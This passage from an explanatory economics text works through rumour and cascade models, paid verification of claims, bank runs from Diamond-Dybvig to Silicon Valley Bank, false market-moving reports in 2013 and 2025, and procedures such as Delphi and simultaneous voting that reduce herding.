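probability of a high return = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*))

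Here *p* is the initial probability of the high return and *q* is the share of people without costs. In the example, the second person should be 77 per cent sure after seeing the first invest. The third, fourth and fifth should be 65, 58 and 53 per cent sure after seeing the person before them invest. The sixth should be slightly less than 50 per cent sure, and should not invest unless it is free. As the line gets longer, seeing the previous person invest gives almost no information.

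In the third version, the rumour spreads through a population like an infection, and everyone knows when it started. If the return is high, more people invest at the outset and the rumour spreads faster, so people who first hear it late should think a high return less likely. If a tenth of the population saw the return at the start and the other numbers stay the same, the first people to hear the rumour should put the chance of a high return at 77 per cent. The chance falls to one half at the moment when about 65 per cent of people would have heard the rumour if the return were high, but only about 29 per cent if it were low. From then on, people who have to pay should ignore the rumour.

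Banerjee concludes that in a wide class of rumour models, some of those who hear a rumour will not act on it, so a rumour cannot mislead everybody. Better information can leave people worse off overall. The speed of the rumour does not affect their welfare, because if it spreads twice as fast, people become suspicious twice as soon, and the same number invest.

This reassuring result requires people to know when the rumour began, how fast it travels and how many people would act on it for reasons of their own. Somebody who hears a rumour about a real bank seldom knows any of this. As the first version shows, people who cannot tell where they are in the chain have no reason to become suspicious, and they may all be wrong.

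### Paying someone to check

One remedy for an unverified claim is to pay people to verify it. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) adds this option to the restaurant-queue model. In its example, a series of firms own the same type of machine and suspect that its design is faulty. Each firm has a private signal from its own machine, sees what earlier firms did and decides whether to act as if the design is faulty.

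Before deciding, a firm can pay for a public test, which has a 1/2 chance of proving that a faulty design is faulty and never finds such proof against a sound one. A firm that finds proof earns a bounty, and a firm that finds nothing cannot hide that. In the main example, the claim is true with probability 1/2, signals have a precision of 3/4, being right is worth 1, the test costs 0.7 and the bounty is 2.

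The results also depend on what firms do when they are indifferent. Cheredina and Lukyanov assume that a firm that considers the claim equally likely to be true or false acts as if it were true, and that a firm indifferent about testing doesn't test.

Without testing, one favourable signal is then enough to start a cascade on "true". The first firm acts on its signal, which raises the odds to 3 to 1. An unfavourable signal takes the second firm back to even odds, and the tie goes to "true". A cascade on "false" takes two unfavourable signals. If the claim is true, the chance of two unfavourable signals before a cascade on "true" begins is:

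(1/4)² / (1 − 1/4 × 3/4) = 1/13

If the claim is false, the chance of wrongly settling on "true" is (1/4)/(13/16), or 4/13. The table compares these figures with what happens when firms can test.

| Outcome | Without testing | With paid testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true: a firm proves it | 0% | 85.9% |
| Claim true: firms settle on "true" without proof | 92.3% | 0% |
| Claim true: firms wrongly settle on "false" | 7.7% | 14.1% |
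| Claim false: firms settle on "false" | 69.2% | 100% |
| Claim false: firms wrongly settle on "true" | 30.8% | 0% |

Testing prevents firms from permanently accepting a false claim, because even firms that believe the claim have a reason to keep checking it. Where a cascade on "true" could otherwise start, a firm with a favourable signal is at least 90 per cent sure that the claim is true. It would act on the claim whatever the test found, but it still tests because it expects to earn at least 0.9 from the bounty and the test costs 0.7. If the claim is false, every test fails, and the failures eventually persuade everyone that it is false.

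The other error, rejecting a true claim, becomes more common for the same reason. Suppose the claim is true and the first firm has a favourable signal. Without testing, its decision would have started a correct cascade at once. Instead it runs a test, which reveals its favourable signal just as the decision would have. Half the time the test fails, and the odds drop from 3 to 1 to 3 to 2. Two unfavourable signals in a row then lower them to 1 to 6, and every later firm settles on "false". The firms are right to treat the failed test as evidence against the claim, since a false claim always fails and a true one fails only half the time, but without the test they would have settled on the right answer.

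Testing cuts the chance of settling on the wrong answer, averaged over true and false claims, from 19 to 7 per cent. Part of that gain comes from the rule for ties. If indifferent firms followed their own signals instead, each kind of error would have a probability of 10 per cent without testing. Results with testing would not change, because a firm at even odds always tests in this example. Testing would then raise one kind of error to 14 per cent and cut the other to zero, reducing the average only from 10 to 7 per cent.

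A bigger bounty does not always help. In another of Cheredina and Lukyanov's examples, signals have a precision of 2/3 and a test costs 0.2.

| Bounty | Wrongly settling on "false" | Wrongly settling on "true" |
|---|---|---|
| No testing available | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Over 0.2, up to 0.45 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Over 0.45, up to 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Over 1, up to 2.6 | 6.3% | 0% |

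When the bounty passes 0.45, firms start to test a claim even after two favourable signals have put the odds at 4 to 1. With a smaller bounty, they would have stopped there and been right if the claim was true. When the claim is true, most of them now go on to prove it, but a few runs of failed tests and unfavourable signals lead the crowd to the wrong answer.

These results assume that a positive test result is conclusive. Cheredina and Lukyanov also consider tests that sometimes give a positive result for a false claim, with a bounty for every positive result. In their main example, if a false claim tests positive less than one time in 14, there is more than a one in four chance that testing of a true claim never ends, because firms keep collecting bounties for confirming what everybody already believes. The sponsor could stop paying after the first positive result, but the claim might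 still be false.

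## How do rumours and false reports set off bank runs and price swings?

A false rumour that a bank is in trouble can come true because withdrawals weaken the bank, whereas diners who wrongly avoid a restaurant do not make its food any worse. Each withdrawal is evidence that somebody thinks the bank is in trouble, and it also leaves less money for those who wait.

### Why a sound bank can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that a run can happen without any bad news about the bank. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. One hundred people each deposit 1, and the bank buys investments that are worth 2 per unit if held to the end but only 1 if sold early. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early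 and divides what is left at the end among the others. People who dislike risk prefer this to holding the investment themselves, which would give them 1 if they needed the money early and 2 if they didn't.

If *n* people withdraw early, the bank has to sell 1.28*n* of its investments to pay them, and the rest double in value:

payment to each person who waits = 2 × (100 − 1.28*n*) / (100 − *n*)

| People who withdraw early | Payment to each person who waits |
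|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

A depositor who can wait should do so if she expects at most 56 people to withdraw. If she expects 57 or more, she should withdraw too, because waiting would get her less than the 1.28 she can have now. Two expectations are therefore self-fulfilling. If everybody expects only the 25 people who can't wait to withdraw, only they do. If everybody expects a run, everybody runs, and the first 78 people in the queue get their 1.28 while the others get next to nothing.

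Diamond and Dybvig write that the change in expectations that starts a run "could depend on almost anything". Diamond's example is a newspaper story that many depositors know to be inaccurate. The story has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change their opinion of the bank, but it may change their opinion of what other depositors will do. A depositor may be certain that the bank is sound but think that everyone else may run. If she withdraws, she gets 1.28 if they don't run and 1 on average if they do, because her place in the queue is random. If she waits, she gets 1.81 if they don't run and nothing if they do. She does better on average by withdrawing if she thinks the chance of a run is above about 35 per cent, and a cautious person would withdraw at a lower chance.

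Diamond argues that a run must start with something that nearly all depositors see and believe that others see, because expected withdrawals have to rise from 25 to 57. A rumour that reaches ten people is not enough, but a queue that stretches into the street might be, so banks have a reason to build lobbies large enough to keep queues inside.

A bank in this model could prevent runs by promising to stop paying out after 25 withdrawals. Everyone who could wait would then be sure of receiving 1.81. Real banks don't know how many customers will need cash, so a limit would leave some of them without it. Deposit insurance avoids this problem if people trust the insurer to pay.

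### When a long queue means nothing

Depositors in the Diamond and Dybvig model learn nothing about the bank from one another. *Banking Panics, Information, and Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Chari and Jagannathan, 1988) models depositors who try to learn about the bank from other people's withdrawals. As the bank-run lecture slides *Lecture 3* summarise it, some depositors know something about the bank's assets, and the others can only watch the queue, which may be long because informed depositors are leaving or because many people happen to need cash.

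Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of being in trouble. A troubled bank always has a long queue, and a sound one has a long queue on one day in six. A long queue therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the odds of trouble from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent. With Diamond's payments, a depositor who withdraws gets 1.28, and one who waits gets 1.81 if the bank is sound. If those who wait at a failed bank get nothing, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1.81, or about 1.09, on average, so the depositor should join the queue even though the bank is more likely than not to be sound.

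Chari and Jagannathan conclude that bank runs can occur even when nobody has bad news. People who join the queue at a bank because it is long add no evidence, like the later members of an information cascade, but they still withdraw money.

### Who runs?

To test whether depositors follow people they know, economists need to know who knows whom. In *Market Contagion*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2000) inferred this from where in Ireland depositors at New York's Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank came from. Most of the bank's depositors in the 1850s were recent Irish immigrants, and the bank had recorded their origins. Immigrants from the same county tended to live near one another and marry one another.

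In December 1854, news that another bank had failed to produce its weekly accounts set off a small run. New York's newspapers insisted that the city's other savings banks were sound, but depositors kept closing accounts at a high rate until the end of the month. A larger run during the national panic of 1857 ended when the savings banks limited withdrawals to 10 per cent of each balance. About 6 per cent of the Emigrant Bank's depositors closed their accounts in the first run and 8.7 per cent in the second.

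County of origin predicted who joined the run better than anything else, including occupation and account size. In the 1857 sample, 74 per cent of people from Kerry closed their accounts, compared with 17 per cent from Donegal. These figures exaggerate how common running was, because the sample included everyone who ran but only a tenth of those who stayed. Correcting for this gives about 22 per cent for Kerry and 2 per cent for Donegal. People who had been with the bank or in the United States longer were less likely to run.

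A depositor's county of origin could reflect something other than social ties. Kelly and Ó Gráda doubt that it reflects financial experience, because people from poor Donegal and Sligo mostly kept their money in the bank, while people from prosperous Dublin and Meath often withdrew theirs. They cannot rule out that depositors from Kerry and Dublin remembered the savings bank frauds there in 1848. If so, some of what looks like copying was spurious herding, in which people acted alike because they had the same memories.

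Ó Gráda and White also studied the Emigrant Bank's records in *Who Panics During Panics?*. They concluded that contagion was the main cause of the 1854 run, but that the 1857 run was mainly a response to news and began with businessmen and other sophisticated customers. Less informed depositors followed. Depositors had some reason to be afraid in 1857, because falling bond and railway share prices threatened the solvency of some savings banks. The Emigrant Bank survived both runs and, according to *Savings Behaviors in a Time of Financial Panics*, never failed.

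*Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) uses minute-by-minute records from a cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat. On 13 March 2001, the state's largest cooperative bank failed after lending heavily to stockbrokers. The bank in the study had almost no dealings with it and no exposure to the stock market. Yet within three days, 3 per cent of its customers with transaction accounts withdrew more than three quarters of their money, and 5.7 per cent of those with term deposits cashed in at least part of their deposits early.

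Deposit insurance covered balances up to 100,000 rupees, about $2,500. Of the 116 transaction customers above this limit, 41 (35 per cent) ran, compared with 2.5 per cent of those who were fully insured. Allowing for other differences, Iyer and Puri estimate that being above the limit made customers about 33 percentage points more likely to run. But few customers exceeded it, so 266 of the 307 who ran were fully insured. They had some reason to run, because when an Indian bank was failing, the central bank usually froze its accounts, let each customer take out about $25, and paid insurance claims only after delays.

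Customers were more likely to run if people they knew had done so. New customers needed an introduction from an existing one, so the bank's records show who some of its customers knew. When several people with the same introducer ran, they stood next to each other in the queue about 35 per cent of the time, against roughly 6 per cent if they had arrived independently. Iyer and Puri measured the effect of contact with a method from the study of infectious diseases. Customers with no runners among their contacts had a 2.8 per cent chance of running, compared with 3.6 per cent for those linked to a runner through an introducer and about 6 per cent for those linked through their neighbourhood.

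Customers were less likely to run if they had banked there for longer or if their household had borrowed from the bank. This was true even of households that had already repaid their loans, so the hope of setting deposits against debts cannot fully explain it. People who first borrowed after the crisis had not been significantly less likely to run, which suggests that the relationship with the bank mattered rather than the kind of person who borrows, but there were too few of them to be sure. Long-standing customers may have known more about the bank. If so, they had a more precise private signal and were right to give the queue less weight.

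The bank survived, but one, three and six months later, at most 11 per cent of the transaction customers who ran had as much money in their accounts as before the run.

Depositors may sometimes learn something by watching others. Schliephake and Shapiro describe a study of another Indian bank, in which Iyer and colleagues found that staff and uninsured depositors were among those who withdrew early.

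### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, had more than $150 billion in uninsured deposits in March 2023. In *Managing Financial Crises*, Barr (2025), who was responsible for bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, describes the bank's last day. On the morning of Thursday 9 March, it had pledged only about $5 billion in assets to the Fed as collateral for loans. It asked for a loan around midday and had spent it within hours. Fed staff worked through the night to find more assets that the bank could pledge, but by morning the bank's managers expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion that day. The state closed the bank on Friday. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail before it, collapsed over several weeks in 2008.

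Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank* quotes Barr as saying that uninsured depositors saw the bank's own actions as a sign of distress. They withdrew more than $40 billion that Thursday. Barr blames the bank's poor management of interest rate risk, so the depositors' fears had a basis. But the bank had so little cash that it could not have survived a run of this size even if its depositors had been wrong. That Sunday, the government promised to protect all deposits at the bank, insured or not, and the panic at other banks subsided.

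In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's role in the run. Tweets with the bank's stock symbol, which investors use, rose sharply at about 9 a.m. on the Thursday. According to Cookson and Schiller, this was about two and a half hours before the general public began to discuss the bank on Twitter. During the run, shares of other regional banks that had already been discussed a lot on Twitter fell 4.3 percentage points more than those of the remaining banks. The difference was 6.6 points in an earlier version of the paper. Banks with many uninsured deposits or other weaknesses lost more deposits if they had also been discussed a lot on Twitter.

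The amount of attention mattered, especially when users widely retweeted the messages, but negative tweets did not make matters worse than other tweets did. This fits Diamond's argument that a run requires a signal that people know others have seen, since even a tweet defending a bank lets depositors know that others are worried. The evidence is not conclusive, because banks that attract a lot of discussion may also be more prone to runs for other reasons.

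### Two false reports, minute by minute

Share prices can react to a false report even faster than depositors do. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers. The table combines times from ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), the agency's own market report (Associated Press, 2013) and Silverstein's *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (2013). The Dow Jones Industrial Average is an index of 30 large American companies.

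| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The hackers tweet that two explosions at the White House have injured President Obama |
| 1:08 | The Dow stands at 14,697 |
| 1:10 | The Dow has fallen to 14,549, a loss of 1 per cent |
| 1:12 | AP announces that the tweet is false |
| 1:13 | The Dow has recovered |
| About 1:22 | Twitter suspends the account, after some 4,000 retweets |

MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports a slightly smaller fall of 143 points. Oil prices and government bond yields also dipped and recovered. Prices seem to have started rising before AP denied the story. This may be because the story never appeared on AP's news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes, and professional traders could check the wire in seconds.

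The second report concerned President Trump's tariffs, which had been driving share prices down. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett's answer was noncommittal, but Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, found that accounts on X exaggerated it into a statement that Trump was considering one. Most of the times below come from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

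| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:00 a.m. | The claim spreads on X |
| 10:15 | A presenter on the business channel CNBC reads it out and promises to look for the source |
| By 10:18 | CNBC shows it in a banner, because an employee wrongly believes that colleagues have confirmed it |
| 10:20 | The news agency Reuters reports it, citing CNBC |
| Within half an hour | The White House denies it |

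*False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7 per cent and then lost nearly all of the gain. The confusion lasted less than half an hour, according to *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (Associated Press, 2025). The price move was several times larger than in 2013, and the reversal took several times longer.

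Traders had no equivalent of the news wire to consult, and the claim was plausible. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day tariff pause for most countries. The report also seemed to gain support as it spread. Someone who saw it on X, on CNBC and from Reuters could have counted three independent sources, an error known as correlation neglect, but NBC News traced the story from X to CNBC and then to Reuters.

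### Can it be rational to buy before checking?

A trader who checks a report before buying may find that the price has already risen. Suppose a report has probability *q* of being true. If it is true, an index will rise by *v* points in total, and if it is false, the index will return to where it started. The index has already risen by *a* points, and by the time the trader has finished checking it will have risen by *b*. Then:

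average gain from buying at once = *q* × *v* − *a*

average gain from checking first = *q* × (*v* − *b*)

Checking first is better than buying at once if *a* is greater than *q* × *b*. Suppose *v* is 7, the index has risen by 1 point (*a*), and it will have risen by 4 (*b*) when the check is complete. Checking is better only if the chance that the report is true (*q*) is less than 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, buying at once gains 1.8 points on average and checking first gains 1.2, so a fast trader can be right to buy on a report she thinks is probably false.

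If checking takes only seconds, *b* is hardly larger than *a*, and it is almost always better to check. The traders who sold on the AP tweet without looking at the wire probably made a mistake, unless they thought that even a few seconds' delay would lose them too much money. Late buyers also have less reason to act before checking, because they have little left to gain. Once the index has risen by 6 of the 7 points, buying at once loses money on average unless the report is at least 86 per cent likely to be true.

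Like Diamond's depositor, a trader may act on a report she knows is false, because she expects others to believe it. If the index stands at 102 and has a 60 per cent chance of reaching 106 before a denial returns it to 100, a trader who buys now and sells at whichever level it reaches first gains 1.6 points on average.

A price rise is poor evidence that a report is true if the buyers have not checked the report. CNBC said it had aired unconfirmed information while chasing news of the market's moves. The price rise therefore helped put the claim on television, where viewers could take the claim as confirmation of the rise.

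An uninsured depositor has a stronger case for acting first. A needless withdrawal usually means losing some interest and an hour of time, while a delay can mean losing most of the deposit. The people who queued at the Emigrant Bank in the last week of the 1854 run gave up a half-yearly interest payment of 3 per cent. If they would have lost everything in a failure, withdrawing was worth it on average for anyone who thought the chance of failure was above about 3 per cent.

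## Which procedures make these errors smaller?

A committee chair or website owner can change the rules under which others decide, unlike a depositor in a queue. They choose who speaks first and what people see before answering, and they can insist that someone check a claim before it spreads.

### Writing estimates down before talking

If everyone writes down an estimate before anyone speaks, the first speaker's number can't anchor the others. In the nominal group technique, members write their estimates, discuss them, and then write final estimates in private, which the organiser averages. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the discussion with a questionnaire. Members answer it, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and they answer again, usually two or three times in all. Because the answers are anonymous, people can change their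 minds without embarrassment.

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) counted the studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one. They beat a plain average of separate people's estimates in 12 studies and lost in two. These counts leave out the size of the differences, and many of the studies used students and simplified questionnaires. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

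In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose final value depended on the right answer.

| Procedure | Average error in percentage points |
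|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

With only 11 groups per procedure, these differences could be due to chance. Only Delphi significantly improved on the average of the members' first estimates. The conditions favored meetings, though, because the students had no boss in the room and mostly knew the same things. They liked nominal groups best and markets least, so having members write down estimates before talking seems to lose little goodwill.

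One drawback of writing down estimates first is that people defend what they have written. In Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, people who had signed their answers rarely gave way to a wrong majority, but the same stubbornness would also keep people from correcting a wrong answer. This is a reason to keep first estimates anonymous.

### Sending round reasons as well as averages

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright asked people to make forecasts and then revise them. Before revising, some saw the group's average, some saw other people's reasons without the average, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to be improvements, and they gained the most accuracy. In other studies, groups that saw only averages did no better, and sometimes worse, than people who answered again without feedback.

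An average shows a member that others disagree with her, but not whether they know anything she doesn't. If the others give reasons, she can check those reasons and see when two colleagues are relying on the same report. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending everyone the average together with anonymous reasons from all members.

More rounds do not always improve accuracy. Gains stopped after the third round in one study and the fourth in another, and members tend to drop out along the way. Members also need to know something about the subject. Computer company staff and naval personnel became more accurate from round to round on questions in their own fields, but less accurate on questions outside them. Adding members may not help much either. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), group size affected how often people changed a forecast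 but not how much they improved.

### Voting at the same moment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs and devices when the decision is difficult. Until 2007, the members voted and gave their reasons one after another. The FDA then told them to vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards. It cited Banerjee's model of herding as one reason for the change.

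Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often experts copied earlier votes. They estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way, but only about 9 per cent of sequential votes went against the voter's own view for this reason.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from before and after a change that stopped members from seeing how their colleagues voted before casting their own votes. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from 45 to 26 per cent, or to about 32 per cent after allowing for differences between the meetings. More than half of the adjusted fall seems to have come from broader discussions rather than from the voting itself. Because members could no longer wait for their colleagues' votes, they had a reason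 to question them beforehand. They put more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally.

The recommendations may also have improved. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, companies later withdrew 6 of 70 from the earlier period for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from the later period. Of the drugs approved without the FDA's most serious safety warning, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after the change, so they had not simply become stricter.

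Drugs from the later period had had less time to reveal problems. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in new warnings remained, but the fall in withdrawals could have been chance. All the committees switched to simultaneous voting at about the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules. The study is good evidence that simultaneous voting changed how the experts talked, but weaker evidence that it made drugs safer.

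Members who cannot see each other's votes can still hear each other speak. On the FDA's panel for heart devices, according to *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether they voted sequentially or simultaneously. This suggests that speaking order matters even when votes are hidden, although copying would not explain the pattern, because late speakers who copied would join the majority.

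### Who should speak first?

The Talmud says that in capital cases the junior judges should give their opinions first, so that they don't just agree with the senior ones. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) tests this rule with a model of experts who speak in turn and care only about seeming well informed. An expert whose private signal contradicts stronger public evidence is probably wrong, so she does better to hide her signal. She reveals it only if it is at least as strong as that evidence, which is also when a diner in the restaurant queue would follow her own signal.

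Suppose senior members' signals are correct with probability 0.8 (a likelihood ratio of 4) and junior members' signals with probability 0.7 (a ratio of about 2.3). Both answers are equally likely at first, and members follow their own signals when the evidence is balanced. The table shows how often the committee reaches the right decision.

| Committee | Seniors speak first | Juniors speak first |
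|---|---|---|
| One senior, two juniors | 80% | 83% |
| Two seniors, two juniors | 86% | 83% |

If the only senior speaks first, neither junior will disagree, and the committee learns just one signal. If the juniors speak first and agree, their evidence is worth 5.4 to 1, which rightly outweighs the senior's. With two seniors, however, both will follow two juniors who agree, so the second senior adds no information, even though the seniors' signals together could be worth 16 to 1 the other way.

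If all members vote at once, the chair learns every signal. She can then achieve the better figure in each row without choosing a speaking order, as long as she knows whose signals are more precise. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, simultaneous reports sometimes beat debate. They also found that when five or more experts are nearly equal in ability, no speaking order brings out all the relevant evidence.

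### Appointing a dissenter

The psychologist Irving Janis, who studied foreign-policy disasters, recommended appointing a group member as devil's advocate. The role gives the others an excuse to discuss awkward facts, but the advocate's objection is not itself evidence that a plan is bad. If a sincere member would object to a bad plan 60 per cent of the time and to a good one 20 per cent of the time, her objection has a likelihood ratio of 3. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the ratio is 1, and the group should change its view only in response to the facts and arguments the advocate raises.

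An objection from a member known to oppose the plan falls in between. If he would object to 90 per cent of bad plans and 70 per cent of good ones, his objection is about 1.3 times as likely when the plan is bad as when it is good. He may still be useful. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that when opinion has swung strongly one way, determined opponents may be the only people who can credibly speak against it.

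Asch's participants followed a wrong majority much less often when they had one ally, but that ally appeared sincere. To get sincere dissent, a chair could collect written estimates and then ask whoever is furthest from the average to explain their estimate.

### Arguing against the anchor

Warning people about anchoring does not reliably help. In a 1996 study by Wilson and colleagues, anchors had as much effect on people who knew about the bias and its direction as on anyone else. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked people to think of reasons the anchor might be wrong.

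An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers to ask what it was worth. He first gave each expert his own guess, either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked whether it was too high or too low. He also told half of the experts that a friend disagreed with the figure, and asked them for arguments against it.

| Experimenter's guess | Average estimate, no arguments requested | Average estimate after arguing against the guess |
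|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |

Arguing against the guess reduced the gap between the two groups from 1,043 marks to 347, so the anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16. Each average comes from only 15 people. The mechanics may also have been polite to a possible customer, and the question about the friend would have made it easier for them to disagree. But politeness doesn't explain why the low estimates rose.

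To rule out politeness as an explanation for anchoring, the researchers gave 31 students anchors of 20 or 80 per cent, told them the numbers were random, and asked them how likely two political events were. Whichever anchor they had seen, some students first had to list three arguments for the event and others three against it. The arguments moved the estimates in the expected direction, but anchoring was not significantly weaker in any group.

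Arguing against an anchor probably adds a pull in the opposite direction rather than removing the anchor's pull, and the added pull can be too strong. Students who saw 80 per cent and argued against the event gave lower estimates, relative to the average, than students who saw 20 per cent and argued for it. These groups had only ten students each, so the reversal may be due to chance, but Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that people may correct for an influence that does not exist. The method is safest when the anchor is clearly irrelevant. A seller's asking price contains some information, so a buyer who argues only against it may end up with an estimate too far from it.

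The procedure was based on the theory of selective accessibility, which later evidence has weakened. It can still work if the theory is wrong, and in the large metastudy, helping people resist the anchor reduced anchoring.

### Publishing facts and slowing rumours

A weak public report does harm if it comes out before anyone in the restaurant queue has chosen, but it helps once a cascade has begun. If each private signal is right with probability 2/3 and the report is only very slightly more accurate, releasing it during a cascade raises the crowd's chance of ending up right from 80 to 84 per cent. It is therefore best to release a weak report only after people have stopped learning from one another, and a conclusive one at once.

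In a bank run, even a true statement that the bank is sound may help only if depositors know that other depositors have seen and believe it.

A website can also ask people to stop and think before they forward a claim. Suppose people forward one claim in ten, whether it is true or false, so receiving a claim is no evidence that it is true. If a question about accuracy makes them forward 9 per cent of true claims and 6 per cent of false ones, a true claim is 1.5 times as likely to be forwarded as a false one, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A compulsory delay that reduces both rates equally leaves the ratio at 1, but it allows time for a denial. In April 2025, a television channel that waited half an hour would not have broadcast the false report of a tariff pause, though the same wait would have delayed a true report. Paying people to check a claim produces new evidence, which a delay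 alone does not, but a few failed checks can lead a crowd to reject a true claim.

### What should later people see?

Hiding earlier choices keeps people's judgements independent, but it also takes away evidence they could have used. The table shows how many people in the restaurant queue choose correctly on average when everyone sees all the earlier choices, and when the first ten see none. The precision is again 2/3.

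| Number of people | Correct if everyone sees earlier choices | Correct if the first ten see nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 79.5 | 87.3 |

The crowd has to reach about 20 people before the gains to later people make up for what the first ten lose. But committee members lose nothing by voting without seeing each other's votes, because they make one decision together after all the votes are in.

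The table probably exaggerates the benefit of hiding choices from real people. Because people often fail to copy when they should, choices in an open queue keep revealing private signals for longer than the model predicts. People can still gain from seeing others' choices, as participants did in Agranov and colleagues' experiment, but in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, participants with excellent signals did better when they guessed first. Asking for an estimate first and then showing the others' answers, as Delphi does, suits both groups if they have time for two rounds.

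Customers cannot judge a product independently until they have tried it, which gives reviewers a reason to be less than frank. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2025) models reviewers who care about future customers. Suppose each visitor to a café gains 2 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. After a mediocre meal, a reviewer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is good. The next visitor would lose 0.1 on average (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1), so an honest review would keep everybody away and nobody would learn any more. The reviewer would prefer one more person to try the café, because if it is good, all later customers will gain.

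Customers who understand this will not take mild praise at face value. Smirnov and Starkov conclude that reviews are inevitably noisy. In the best arrangement, reviewers report very good and very bad experiences truthfully but do not distinguish between moderate ones, so later customers do not get that detail. Using a related model in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, Bénabou and Vellodi (2025) found that people would disclose only extreme experiences and that customers should take silence as bad news.

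Hörner, in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, analysed a website that recommends a new product slightly too often at first, so that people try it sooner than they would if they could see all the evidence. The early customers bear the risk of this experiment, and the site cannot exaggerate much, or customers would stop following its recommendations.
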